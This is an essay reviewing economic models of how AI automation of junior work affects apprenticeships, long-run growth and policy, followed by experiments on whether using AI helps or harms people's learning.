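The supervision threshold plays the same role in the argument as the floor, but it depends on whether a person can tell when the AI is wrong rather than whether she can outperform it. Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. An editor can see that a translation reads badly without being able to produce a better one at the same speed. Checking can also be harder, as when a reviewer must stay alert enough to catch one flawed contract among a hundred. A novice might therefore become useful as a checker well before or well after she can outperform the AI at the task.

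The bargain also depends on the kind of AI. In his slides, Garicano distinguishes AI that works alone, like a colleague, from AI that only advises a person. AI that works alone competes with the novice, while AI that advises her raises her output from her first day, so she can give the expert more in return for training. But she can also earn more if she leaves, and the expert then has less left to offer her. In the footnote's version of the model, where the novice starts at a, training shortens by as much as it does when AI replaces her, but nobody has to support her while she climbs to the floor.

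### When teaching costs something

In the version of the model worked out above, the expert makes a profit at any ratio greater than 1. At a ratio of 1.01, he would train someone for about five weeks for a small profit. Training becomes very short but never stops, so another factor would have to cause the collapse that Garicano and Rayo warn of. That factor is most likely the cost of teaching, and Garicano says in his slides that the risk is greatest where the cost of bringing in a new person is high.

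Suppose recruiting a novice and getting her started costs the expert the equivalent of two years of a trained person's output. At a ratio of 2 he earns 3.47, which more than covers that cost, but at 1.2 he would earn only 1.52, so he doesn't take her on. With the ceiling at 1, he stops taking novices on when the ratio falls below about 1.3, where training would have lasted around two and a half years. An outsider would see apprenticeships get gradually shorter and then disappear, and might reasonably have taken the shortening as a sign that training was becoming more efficient.

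The cost of recruiting and training juniors varies widely. *Working to learn* (Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2021) cites figures of $25,000 to more than $80,000 per apprentice for German companies, and about $170,000 at a Siemens plant in Charlotte, North Carolina. A Slaw columnist found that one law firm's student recruitment program cost nearly $500,000 a year in lawyers' time and expenses before the students had done any billable work.

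Law firms could overlook much of the cost of teaching juniors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious*, juniors learned by saving an old document under a new name and revising it, which kept training inside billable hours and required little explicit investment. Once AI produces the draft, a partner who wants a junior to learn has to set aside time for it, so the firm notices the cost just as the benefit has shrunk.

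The simple model ignores the time teaching takes. At a ratio of 1.2, it would require the expert to bring a novice to 83 percent of full knowledge on her first day. When Fudenberg and colleagues add a limit on how fast anyone can learn, every efficient apprenticeship has two phases. In the first, the novice learns as fast as she can, and her employer may pay her more than she produces. In the second, the employer slows the teaching and recovers what it is owed. The second phase never disappears entirely, however hard employers compete for novices.

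In a model like this, if AI raises the minimum skill a novice needs to be useful, she takes longer to reach that level and has less left to learn afterwards. The employer would have to support her for longer and would have less time to recover its money.

### Loans, contracts and other ways to pay

A novice does routine work in exchange for training because she has no money to pay for it and cannot commit herself to stay. If she had the money or could make that commitment, she could compensate the employer without doing routine work.

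In the 2013 model, a novice with modest savings hands them over to the expert and learns no faster than before. With r at 10 percent, paying shortens her training only if she can offer more than about 3.68 years of a trained person's output, because up to that point she would rather pay than lose the place. But even a small payment could decide whether she gets trained at all. In the example where taking someone on costs the expert two years' output, a novice at a ratio of 1.2 who brought one year's output in cash would raise his earnings from 1.52 to 2.52 years' output. That would cover his cost, so he would accept her. This is the reasoning behind proposals for training loans, though a lender would still have no collateral.

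A binding promise to stay would work even better. Fudenberg and Rayo note that with one, the employer would teach a novice everything at once and then have her work just long enough to cover the cost. The law generally does not let people give up their freedom to quit, but licences and certificates partly substitute for such a promise. A surgical resident who leaves halfway cannot practise as a surgeon, however much she has learned, so her hospital can count on her staying until the end. A junior programmer can change jobs without a certificate, so other things being equal, AI should disrupt training in programming sooner than in surgery.

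Skills that are worth more inside the firm have a similar effect. Garicano and Rayo show that if a trained worker needs something the employer owns, such as a trademark or a factory, the employer can keep taking a share of her output after training ends. The employer therefore has a reason to train her that does not depend on what she produces as a beginner.

In return for training, juniors can also do work that AI does not do. In Fudenberg and Rayo's model, an apprentice divides her time between skilled tasks, which she does better as she learns, and menial ones, which she does equally well at any stage. She starts with a lot of menial work and does less of it over time. Their examples include surgical residents, who in a 1992 study worked an average of 98 hours a week, about 20 of them on menial tasks. They also cite the apprentices of the Tokyo sushi chef Jiro, who massage each batch of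 octopus for 40 to 50 minutes during some ten years of training.

A language model cannot prepare ingredients in a kitchen or put in an intravenous line. But the menial work of a law firm or an investment bank consists mostly of reading and writing documents, which is the work AI has taken over first. An apprentice chef can still offer menial work in exchange for training, while a first-year associate increasingly has to offer something a partner could not get from software.

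## What losing apprenticeships could do to growth

A partner deciding whether to train associates considers what they will cost and earn for her firm, but she has little reason to consider the people those associates would themselves train twenty years later. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, modeled a whole economy that includes these later trainees. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) shows that automating junior work can raise output immediately and still slow growth for generations. The paper has changed substantially since its September 2025 version, which also estimated how large the slowdown might be.

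### Growth by copying good practice

In both versions, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices do routine tasks for experts and pick up tacit knowledge from them. Machines can do some of the same tasks, but nobody learns anything when a machine does them.

The economy grows when good practice spreads, even if nobody invents anything new. Suppose a partner at a law firm has an unusually good way of finding problems in contracts. She trains several associates, each of them later trains several more, and within two generations of trainees the method is common and output is higher.

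Firms in the model automate too much because experts are not paid for the full value of training novices. Suppose a novice would produce $70,000 of work in a year for a leading expert, while a machine would produce $100,000 and cost $20,000 to rent. The expert gains $80,000 from the machine and at most $70,000 from the novice, even if the novice works for nothing. Working for the expert would raise the novice's later earnings by $200,000, so she would be willing to work unpaid and pay the expert the $10,000 difference. But like the novice in Garicano and Rayo's model, she has no savings and cannot borrow, so the expert rents the machine. Ide also counts the effect on everyone else, because a novice who misses this training will be a worse teacher later.

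The two versions differ on whether letting novices pay would be enough. In the 2025 version it would not, because outsiders cannot see what an expert knows, so she can never charge the full value of her knowledge. In the 2026 version outsiders can see how good an expert is, though not how she does it. The main problem there is that wages cannot fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide points to McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, which accept 0.6 and 1 percent of applicants, but acknowledges that firms also turn people away for other reasons, such as lack of ability.

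### The 2025 estimate

In the 2025 version, society's stock of tacit knowledge grows by a factor of (L + ν)^θ each generation. L is the amount of entry-level work novices do, and ν is society's capacity to produce new ideas. θ reflects how much better the best practices are than ordinary ones. When θ is high, an extra chance to learn is worth more, because the next practice a novice sees may be far better than any she knows.

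If AI takes over a share a of the novices' tasks, L falls to (1 − a)L. Converting generations into years gives the fall in annual growth, in percentage points:

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| g | Annual growth in output per person before the change | 2%, the US average over 150 years |
| a | Share of novices' tasks that AI takes over | 5% or 30% |
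| x | Part of growth that comes from spreading existing knowledge, defined as (L/(L + ν))^θ | 0.65 |
| θ | How far the best practices are ahead of the rest | 0.5 |
| T | Years that a person spends as a novice, and again as an expert | 20 |

With these values, x^(1/θ) is 0.65 squared, or 0.4225, and θ/T is 0.025. If AI takes over 5 percent of the tasks, the inner bracket is 1 − 0.05 × 0.4225, or 0.9789. Raising that to the power 0.025 gives 0.99947. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 102 gives a loss of about 0.05 percentage points a year, which would lower growth from 2 percent to roughly 1.95 percent. If AI takes over 30 percent, the inner bracket is 0.8733, and raising it to the same power gives 0.99662. The loss is then about 0.35 points a year, which would lower growth to roughly 1.65 percent.

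These losses look small but accumulate. Ide compares them with two forecasts of AI's productivity gains, assuming the full gain arrives in 2035. Daron Acemoglu of MIT forecast a gain of 0.71 percent from automating about 5 percent of tasks. In the model, slower learning cancels out this gain by 2050, and by 2100 output is 2.7 percent lower than it would have been without AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast a gain of 7 percent from automating about 30 percent of tasks. Slower learning cancels out that gain by 2055, and output is 14 percent lower by 2100.

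If new junior jobs replace the lost ones after one generation, growth recovers, but output stays permanently below its old path because the knowledge that failed to spread in the meantime is not recovered. The shortfall is 0.36 percent in the first case and 0.01 percent in the second, where the larger gain from AI almost exactly offsets the loss.

Ide calls the exercise "neither a formal calibration nor a forecast". It leaves out anything AI might add to innovation and assumes that novices learn nothing from one another. The comparison with the forecasts also weighs a one-time rise in productivity against a loss that recurs every year, whereas an AI that kept improving, or that discovered better methods itself, would add gains every year too.

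The inputs are uncertain as well. Ide bases x on two estimates of the share of growth due to knowledge crossing borders, 40 and 25 percent. Ide takes the midpoint and doubles it, assuming that knowledge spreading within a country contributes as much to growth. If θ is 0.28, a figure from another study, the losses fall to 0.02 and 0.10 points.

The value of x also does not match the evidence for it. The formula compares growth factors, and growth of 2 percent a year for 20 years gives a factor of 1.49. With x at 0.65, learning from experts would supply a factor of 0.65 × 1.49, or 0.97, which on its own means a slight decline. For learning alone to supply 65 percent of the growth in each generation, x would have to be 0.89. The losses would then be about 0.10 and 0.68 points, nearly twice as large.

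The shares of automated tasks are also dated, since they come from 2023 and 2024 studies of what AI could do. If AI took over every entry-level task, the formula with its original values would give a loss of 1.4 percentage points, leaving growth at about 0.6 percent, all of it from new ideas.

### Every novice has a job, but some have worse teachers

The problem is different in the 2026 version. A novice works for only one expert and ends up with exactly that expert's skill, so the outcome depends on which expert she works for.

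Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert needs four novices to run a project. Only the best 25 experts can find staff. The novices learn from them, so in the next generation every expert has the skill of someone in the old top quarter. Now suppose machines take over half of the novices' tasks, so each project needs only two novices and 50 experts can find staff. All 100 novices still have jobs and get practice, but half of them now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th.

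Output rises immediately, because the machines are better at the tasks they take over and 25 more experts are producing. But the next generation, which will teach the one after it, is less skilled than it would have been, even though the number of junior jobs has not changed.

In this version, long-run output grows by a factor of n^θ each generation, where n is the number of novices per expert. With θ at 0.5, output doubles each generation when each expert has four novices and rises by 41 percent when each has two. If a generation lasts 20 years, those rates are equivalent to 3.5 and 1.7 percent a year.

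In the model, growth continues only if novices always have somebody much better to copy. The model therefore assumes that a few experts are enormously more skilled than the rest, with no upper limit on skill. Ide interprets this as a stock of good ideas that people have yet to find. If the best experts were only moderately ahead, growth would eventually fade, however many novices each of them trained.

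The slowdown also may not leave people worse off overall. Today's generation gains and later ones lose, so the total depends on how much weight the future gets. Ide proves that automation raises total welfare if people discount the future at more than a certain rate, and lowers it if they discount at less than that rate.

AI could speed up the spread of good practice if it saved the best experts enough time to take on more novices in total. In the example, an expert who needs two novices per project instead of four would have to run more than twice as many projects. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, perhaps because the time savings are still limited or because experts have limited attention. New kinds of work that need junior labor raise growth even without these time savings, because the best experts then hire more novices.

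The 2026 version drops the 2025 estimates from its abstract, and its outline has no section for them. The same calculation can still be done with its growth formula. Growth of 2 percent a year requires about 2.2 novices per expert. Removing 5 percent of novices' tasks lowers growth by 0.13 percentage points, and removing 30 percent lowers it by 0.91. These losses are more than twice the 2025 estimates because all growth in the basic 2026 model comes from copying experts. The difference shows how much the result depends on that assumption, and the new figures are no better as a forecast than the old ones.

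There is little evidence on who learns from whom. Ide cites a study in which Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais used office closures and a later return to the office to study engineers at a large American company. Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, and other firms were more likely to hire them away. This supports the idea that it matters who teaches juniors. The only evidence that AI is moving juniors to weaker teachers is anecdotes of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

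### AI assistants that give expert advice

AI can also advise experts instead of replacing novices. The 2025 version models this as an assistant of fixed skill that experts can pay to use. Experts less skilled than the assistant perform at its level when they consult it, while more skilled experts gain nothing.

If people no longer learn from one another, output settles at the level of the AI assistant instead of the level of an untrained person. But automation already reduces the number of apprenticeships that experts offer, and the assistant also reduces the number of novices who want one. They know it will be there when they become experts, so they have less reason to accept hard work and low pay in order to learn. An economy that would have kept growing without the assistant can therefore stagnate with it.

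The effect on growth depends largely on whether people can learn from the AI assistant's advice. Ide assumes that the assistant's reasoning is opaque, so a novice who watches an expert use it learns only to ask it. If it could explain its reasoning, the first generation would learn from its explanations and teach the next, and people would still have an incentive to learn. He therefore recommends that governments promote AI systems that can explain their reasoning, but notes that vendors have a reason to resist because customers who learn from a product need it less.

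Ide also assumes that only experts can use the assistant, that it cannot run a project alone, and that its skill stays fixed, but discusses what would happen if its skill grew. In the worst case, AI improves quickly, people stop learning from each other, and AI then stalls. If AI kept improving faster than human knowledge would have grown, it would become the better source of growth.

### One technology, two possible outcomes

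A consulting firm might use AI to do the market research that juniors used to do. Its managers might also use AI to design a service the firm could not offer before, which creates new work for juniors. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models both uses together and finds that cheaper technology can lead to opposite outcomes in otherwise identical economies.

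Workers in this model learn from the tasks they do. Their skill grows at the rate φ = δ(f − τ), where f is the number of tasks that exist, τ is the number that firms have automated and δ is the speed of learning. Workers eventually become managers, who create and maintain tasks instead of carrying them out. Managers with more skill sustain more tasks.

Neither firms nor workers take account of how their choices affect φ. A worker can take her skill to any firm in the industry, so no firm gains much by leaving work unautomated for her to learn from. Becker's trainee could pay for training by accepting a lower wage, but here one worker's wage is too small to change what a firm automates, so many workers would have to accept lower pay together.

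If workers are learning quickly, they put off becoming managers because staying makes them more skilled, and when they do move up they create many tasks. With so many skilled people still doing the work, labor is cheap, so firms automate less. That leaves workers plenty to learn from, so they keep learning quickly. If workers are learning slowly, they become managers early, with little skill. Few people are left to do the work, so wages per unit of skill are high and firms automate more. That leaves workers little to learn from, so they keep learning slowly.

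Afrouzi and colleagues derive an equation for a simplified version of the model:

φ/φ̄ + ln(1 − φ/χ)/ε = 1 + ln q

Here φ̄ is the learning rate if firms automated nothing, χ is the rate at which people die and beginners replace them, ε reflects how quickly the technology gets worse at harder tasks, and q is an index of the technology's price. As learning speeds up, the first term rises and the second falls, so two learning rates can fit the same price. The table shows the solutions for the learning rate, as multiples of χ, using illustrative values of 1.5χ for φ̄ and 4 for ε.

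| Price index | Slow-learning outcome | Fast-learning outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.93 |

As the price falls, people learn faster in one economy and stop learning in the other. In the last row, the slow-learning economy has automated every task. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap, in which the technology is cheap and powerful but nobody has the skill to create much new work with it.

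The simplified model leaves out any help AI gives managers, so its two possible outcomes must come from the link between learning, wages and automation. Both outcomes still occur in the numerical examples when the full model includes that help. An economy where people can learn little on the job often has only one possible outcome, so the trap is mainly a danger in occupations where people learn a lot by working.

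Output and the welfare of people starting work are higher in the fast-learning outcome, but profits are nearly the same in both. Firms save enough through automation to make up for having fewer tasks, so their owners would have little reason to push for the better outcome. Most of the analysis compares economies that have already reached a steady state, so it explains less about how an economy ends up in one outcome or the other. The numerical example uses assigned parameters, so it cannot show which outcome any real economy is closer to.

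### Why tax one use of AI and subsidise another

Firms in this model automate too many existing tasks and spend too little on creating new ones. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that a blanket tax on AI could backfire. It would discourage the excess automation but reduce spending on new tasks even further, because managers need the same technology to create them.

They propose taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidizing spending on new ones. The consulting firm would pay tax on what it earns from automated market research and get money back for developing its new service. The tax and subsidy have the same rate because firms automate too much and create too few new tasks for the same reason. Workers learn from an extra task in the same way whether the firm kept it for them or created it. The rate should be highest when the economy is closest to the trap.

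A tax office would find the two uses hard to separate, because the consulting firm may use a single AI subscription for both and would have an incentive to describe its automation as product development. The subsidy also depends on new tasks going to people who can learn from them, and a new service that AI delivers from the first day would add nothing to φ.

The 2025 version of Ide's paper suggests subsidies for mentoring and training, and taxes to discourage excessive automation of entry-level work. The 2026 version points towards loans to novices or subsidies for places with the best experts, which would be the most direct remedies if the problem is that novices can't pay for those places.

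### Swings in hiring, and knowledge that everyone shares

Firms may also overshoot before their staffing settles. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models how AI changes the number of juniors per senior. Afrouzi and colleagues summarise the result as firms swinging between a pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom, and a diamond, with few juniors and more people in the middle. According to Ide, the model also produces hiring freezes.

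A pause in junior hiring could lead to a shortage of seniors and then a surplus. Suppose juniors take five years to become seniors, and a firm stops hiring them for two years because AI can do their work. Five years after the freeze begins, the firm will have no juniors ready to become seniors for two years. If it then hires extra juniors to catch up, it will have too many seniors five years later and may cut back again. A collapse in junior hiring could therefore be temporary, although a lawyer who graduated during the freeze would gain little from the recovery.

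*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about people's own effort to learn. *Practice Makes Perfect*, a blog post from the Inter-American Development Bank, explains that AI may weaken people's incentive to acquire knowledge specific to their own situation, and so gradually erode the knowledge that later decisions depend on. The main worry is AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. If a doctor lets an agent work out an unusual case, she saves effort, but her colleagues lose whatever she would have discovered and passed on.

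This model can also have more than one long-run outcome, including one in which human learning shuts down, but its remedy is different. According to Afrouzi and colleagues, the best policy acts on the accuracy of the AI's information instead of taxing how firms use it. If that meant giving doctors a less accurate tool, the policy would be hard to defend to their patients.

### What would tell the models apart

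In all of these models, AI can damage the supply of expertise, but that alone does not justify government action. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) show in *Immiserizing Automation* that automating junior tasks can lower long-run output even when markets work well. Automation shifts earnings to later in life, which makes careers that need long experience less attractive, so fewer people choose them and the supply of experienced workers falls. Long-run output drops if the automation saved little money to begin with. But the transition is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. A government could still decide to help later generations at others' expense.

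| Model | Source of the problem | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ide, 2026 version | Novices can't pay the best experts for places | Novices move to weaker teachers and growth slows | Loans, or subsidies for the best places |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | Firms and workers ignore their effect on learning across the industry | Cheaper AI speeds up learning in one outcome and ends it in the other | Tax on automation profits and an equal-rate subsidy for creating tasks |
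| Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar | People ignore what their learning adds to shared knowledge | People learn less and shared knowledge erodes | Policy on the accuracy of AI's information |
| Asriyan and colleagues | No market failure | Fewer people choose careers that need long experience | None that makes nobody worse off |

A fall in junior employment, which payroll studies report in some occupations, is not enough to choose between them. To test the 2026 version of Ide's model, researchers would need data linking juniors to their employers and, ideally, to their supervisors. The model predicts that the leading firms take fewer juniors per senior while weaker firms take more. If junior hiring fell by the same proportion at strong and weak firms, the fall would have some other cause.

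Data on applications would also help distinguish between the explanations. If there are too few places for novices to work with good experts, the best firms should still have many applicants. If people are giving up on careers that pay off late, as Asriyan and colleagues suggest, fewer should apply to law school or accept junior posts. The AI assistant in Ide's 2025 version would also reduce applications, so researchers would need to ask people why they didn't apply.

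Researchers could use data on pay and promotions to detect a slide towards the slow-learning trap. In that outcome, people become managers early and with little skill, and those who still do the work are highly paid relative to their skill. In the fast-learning outcome, promotion comes later. An employer might easily mistake faster promotion for a sign that AI was helping people learn, so researchers would also have to test what newly promoted managers can do. They would also need to count the new tasks that firms create for juniors, because cheaper AI should increase that number in the fast-learning outcome.

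If hiring swings as Friebel and colleagues describe, junior hiring would recover once firms ran short of seniors, possibly to above its old level. It will take years to see whether this happens. The loss of effort that worries Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar could appear much sooner, even in firms where juniors kept the same jobs, tasks and supervisors. Those juniors would know less than before when they had to work without AI.

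## Experiments on learning with AI

Researchers measure how AI affects learning by giving it to a randomly chosen group of learners, then comparing how well they and a group without AI perform unaided. Tests vary in length and difficulty, so researchers usually express the difference between groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a learner from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, and a gain of 0.7 moves her to about the 76th. Results so far range from clear losses to large gains.

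### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that lets a program do several things at once. None had used Trio before, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every second while other parts of the program run, and fetching records while handling missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete, correct answer if asked. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could, then gave them a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

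The programmers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 1 time in 100. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was slightly faster, but not significantly so (p = 0.39). Some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant. However, four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

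Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median number of errors was three without AI and one with it. A common mistake was to run a function and give Trio the result, instead of giving Trio the function itself so that it could control when the function ran. To fix this, programmers had to work out how Trio schedules its work, which the quiz covered. The gap in quiz scores between the groups was also widest on the questions about finding errors. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not randomise how many errors people encountered.

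Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did with the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
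| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as programmers without AI, so the other 12 account for the whole gap. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score, which suggests that effort helps only if it is spent on understanding the code.

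But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked it to explain things may already have been more curious. They should be compared with equally curious programmers in the other group, who may have scored well above 67 percent.

The experiment took about an hour, and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it is unclear whether the gap would have lasted. None of the participants needed Trio for their job, and the chat assistant is much weaker than the tools programmers use now. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do more of the work to harm learning more.

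The researchers also found it hard to stop participants from using AI. In two early pilots, 25 to 35 percent of those told to work without it used it anyway. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Trials without such checks may miss a real difference between the groups, because people in both use AI.

### Worse without AI, and quicker to give up

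Adults who have used AI can do worse once it is removed, even at something they learned at school. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked people recruited online to solve 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution, so they could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

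The first experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could reach three with the AI's help. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand, which left 585 people. Those who had used the AI solved 71 percent of problems after losing it, and those who had never had it solved 77 percent. This gap was smaller than in the first experiment. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10 percent against 7, but that difference could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after losing the AI.

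Ten minutes of using a chatbot is unlikely to have made participants forget how to do fractions. The group without AI had just practised on increasingly hard problems, and the group with AI may have come to expect instant answers. Budzyń and colleagues suspected something similar of the Polish doctors who found fewer growths in colonoscopies without AI. Pay in Liu's experiments did not depend on correct answers, so skipping problems did not reduce it. A junior employee whose manager is waiting for the work would probably give up less easily.

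In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems unaided, while people who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI. People who had access to the AI but said they did not use it solved 89 percent, well above the group without AI, even though the researchers found no significant differences between these groups in the screening test. The AI can't have taught the non-users anything, so how people chose to use it must partly reflect differences between the people.

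Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students in Turkey GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then tested them without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in the exam. To try to prevent this harm, the study gave other students a version that offered hints instead of solutions. They did 127 percent better in practice than students without AI, but only about as well in the exam.

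The 17 percent loss here is much smaller than the 17-point loss in the Trio experiment. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, convert the 17 percent to 0.19 standard deviations, which is about 5 percentage points on the exam.

### Trials in which AI helped

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont and found that AI helped. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and about two-thirds of that group used the ChatGPT account the researchers provided. Supervisors in the room watched for cheating.

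On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3 percent. This was a gain of 0.28 standard deviations (Fan gives 0.27, from an earlier version of the paper). A week later the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). When everyone wrote a second essay without AI, graders also rated the AI group's essays more highly, though that result was uncertain too.

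The tests were short, so 7.2 points is about a third of one question. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and the gain falls to 0.15 when those who admitted it are excluded. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the smaller gain measured then is easier to trust.

Contractor and Reyes also compiled 14 other trials that gave students AI and then tested them without it. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.29). They left out trials of working professionals, so this average does not include the Trio experiment.

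The trials in the average differ widely. In Sierra Leone, 48 mathematics classes either used Google's Gemini in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks or continued as usual, and the classes with Gemini gained 0.26. Dental students in Wuhan who had ChatGPT as well as instructional videos scored 0.67 higher on a practical simulator task. But medical interns in Guangzhou learned no more from two weeks of teaching with ChatGPT than from ordinary bedside teaching, and neither ChatGPT nor a specially designed tutor improved programming students' knowledge in Munich. The average of 0.19 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular use of AI. Researchers may also be less likely to publish disappointing results. Fan cites a pooled analysis of mathematics trials that found substantial publication bias, and a review of 56 studies, of which only 21 percent had enough participants to meet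 minimum standards.

One of the 14 trials, *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), compared two ways of using the same assistant. Students reviewed material on construction engineering in three groups: one had lecture slides, one could ask an AI whatever they liked, and one followed a five-step sequence of prompts. Contractor and Reyes calculate that students who followed the steps scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides, but unguided use of AI made almost no difference (0.09). The benefit was mainly on questions that required explanation and reasoning.

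The study had 95 students in three groups, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The steps came from a theory of how people learn, and no group followed similar steps without AI, so some or all of the gain may have come from a better way of studying rather than from the AI.

### Whether the learner keeps thinking

The most common explanation for these conflicting results is that AI harms learning when it does the learner's thinking and helps when the learner still has to think. A student writing an essay on gene editing still has to fit the answer into her argument if she asks AI why the technique sometimes cuts the wrong piece of DNA, but she has nothing left to work out if she asks it to write the essay. This explanation fits the results for the programmers who asked about concepts, the adults who asked for hints and the Turkish students whose AI withheld solutions.

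Fan sorts the evidence by what researchers randomised, which shows how much of this explanation they have tested. In three experiments, including Bastani's, they randomised the kind of help people got. In the second, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The third compared kinds of AI feedback among 329 students, who were much more likely to revise their work after specific instructions than after prompts to reflect on it. This suggests that beginners can be left to do too much of the thinking themselves, although students can revise their work without learning from it.

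In a larger set of experiments, including those by Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Contractor and Reyes, researchers randomised only access to AI. These experiments can show the effect of access in a particular setting, but they cannot isolate the effects of different ways of using AI, because participants chose how to use it. Records of ordinary use, Fan's third category, cover far more people but usually include no test of what they learned.

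Fan concludes that none of these studies randomised who did the thinking. Researchers can control whether the AI gives a student hints or a complete answer, but she may follow the hints without thinking or check every line of the answer. To test whether thinking explains the learning, they would have to measure students' thinking as well as their scores. Otherwise it is easy to argue in a circle by assuming that anyone who learned must have been thinking.

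Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four, steering raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. These included the Turkish trial, the construction engineering trial and one that required pupils to take notes. In the other two, the Munich tutor was no better than plain ChatGPT, and written advice to students learning Esperanto in Nottingham stopped some of them pasting in questions but did not raise their exam scores.

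A trial in Berlin also casts doubt on the idea that students always learn more by thinking before they ask AI for help. University students who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session gained 0.34 standard deviations, while those who first had to read alone for ten minutes gained only 0.13, too little to rule out chance. Perhaps the tutor was most useful when students first met a difficult passage.

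*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the explanation by randomly varying how many points people were charged for help. The 124 participants put six objects in order using logical clues. Some could spend points to learn where one object belonged, and others had no help. People charged fewer points used help about twice as often as those charged more, and later improved least when they had to work alone. Both differences were statistically weak. All the groups ended up equally accurate, but people who had been charged fewer points took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no help.

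Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share of the time working alone improved more, and after accounting for this, the number of requests made no difference. This fits the explanation well, but participants chose when to ask, so working alone may not have caused the improvement.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve positions in the board games Connect Four and Othello, first with GPT-5.5 and then without it. People who explained their reasoning to the assistant tended to play better alone afterwards, and those who asked it for the solution tended to play worse. But better players may simply have had more reasoning to explain.

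The evidence is strong enough to recommend some habits, because they have little downside. Learners can ask for an explanation along with an answer, try to fix an error before asking about it, or do the work themselves and have the AI criticise it. The evidence gives much weaker support to the assumption that a firm's juniors will learn as long as someone tells them to use AI thoughtfully, since such advice did not help the Nottingham students.

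### Time that learners save

The results also differ because some trials fixed how long people studied. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups spent about 33 minutes studying. The students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They had little else to do in the lab, but a student at home can finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn that their result does not mean wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

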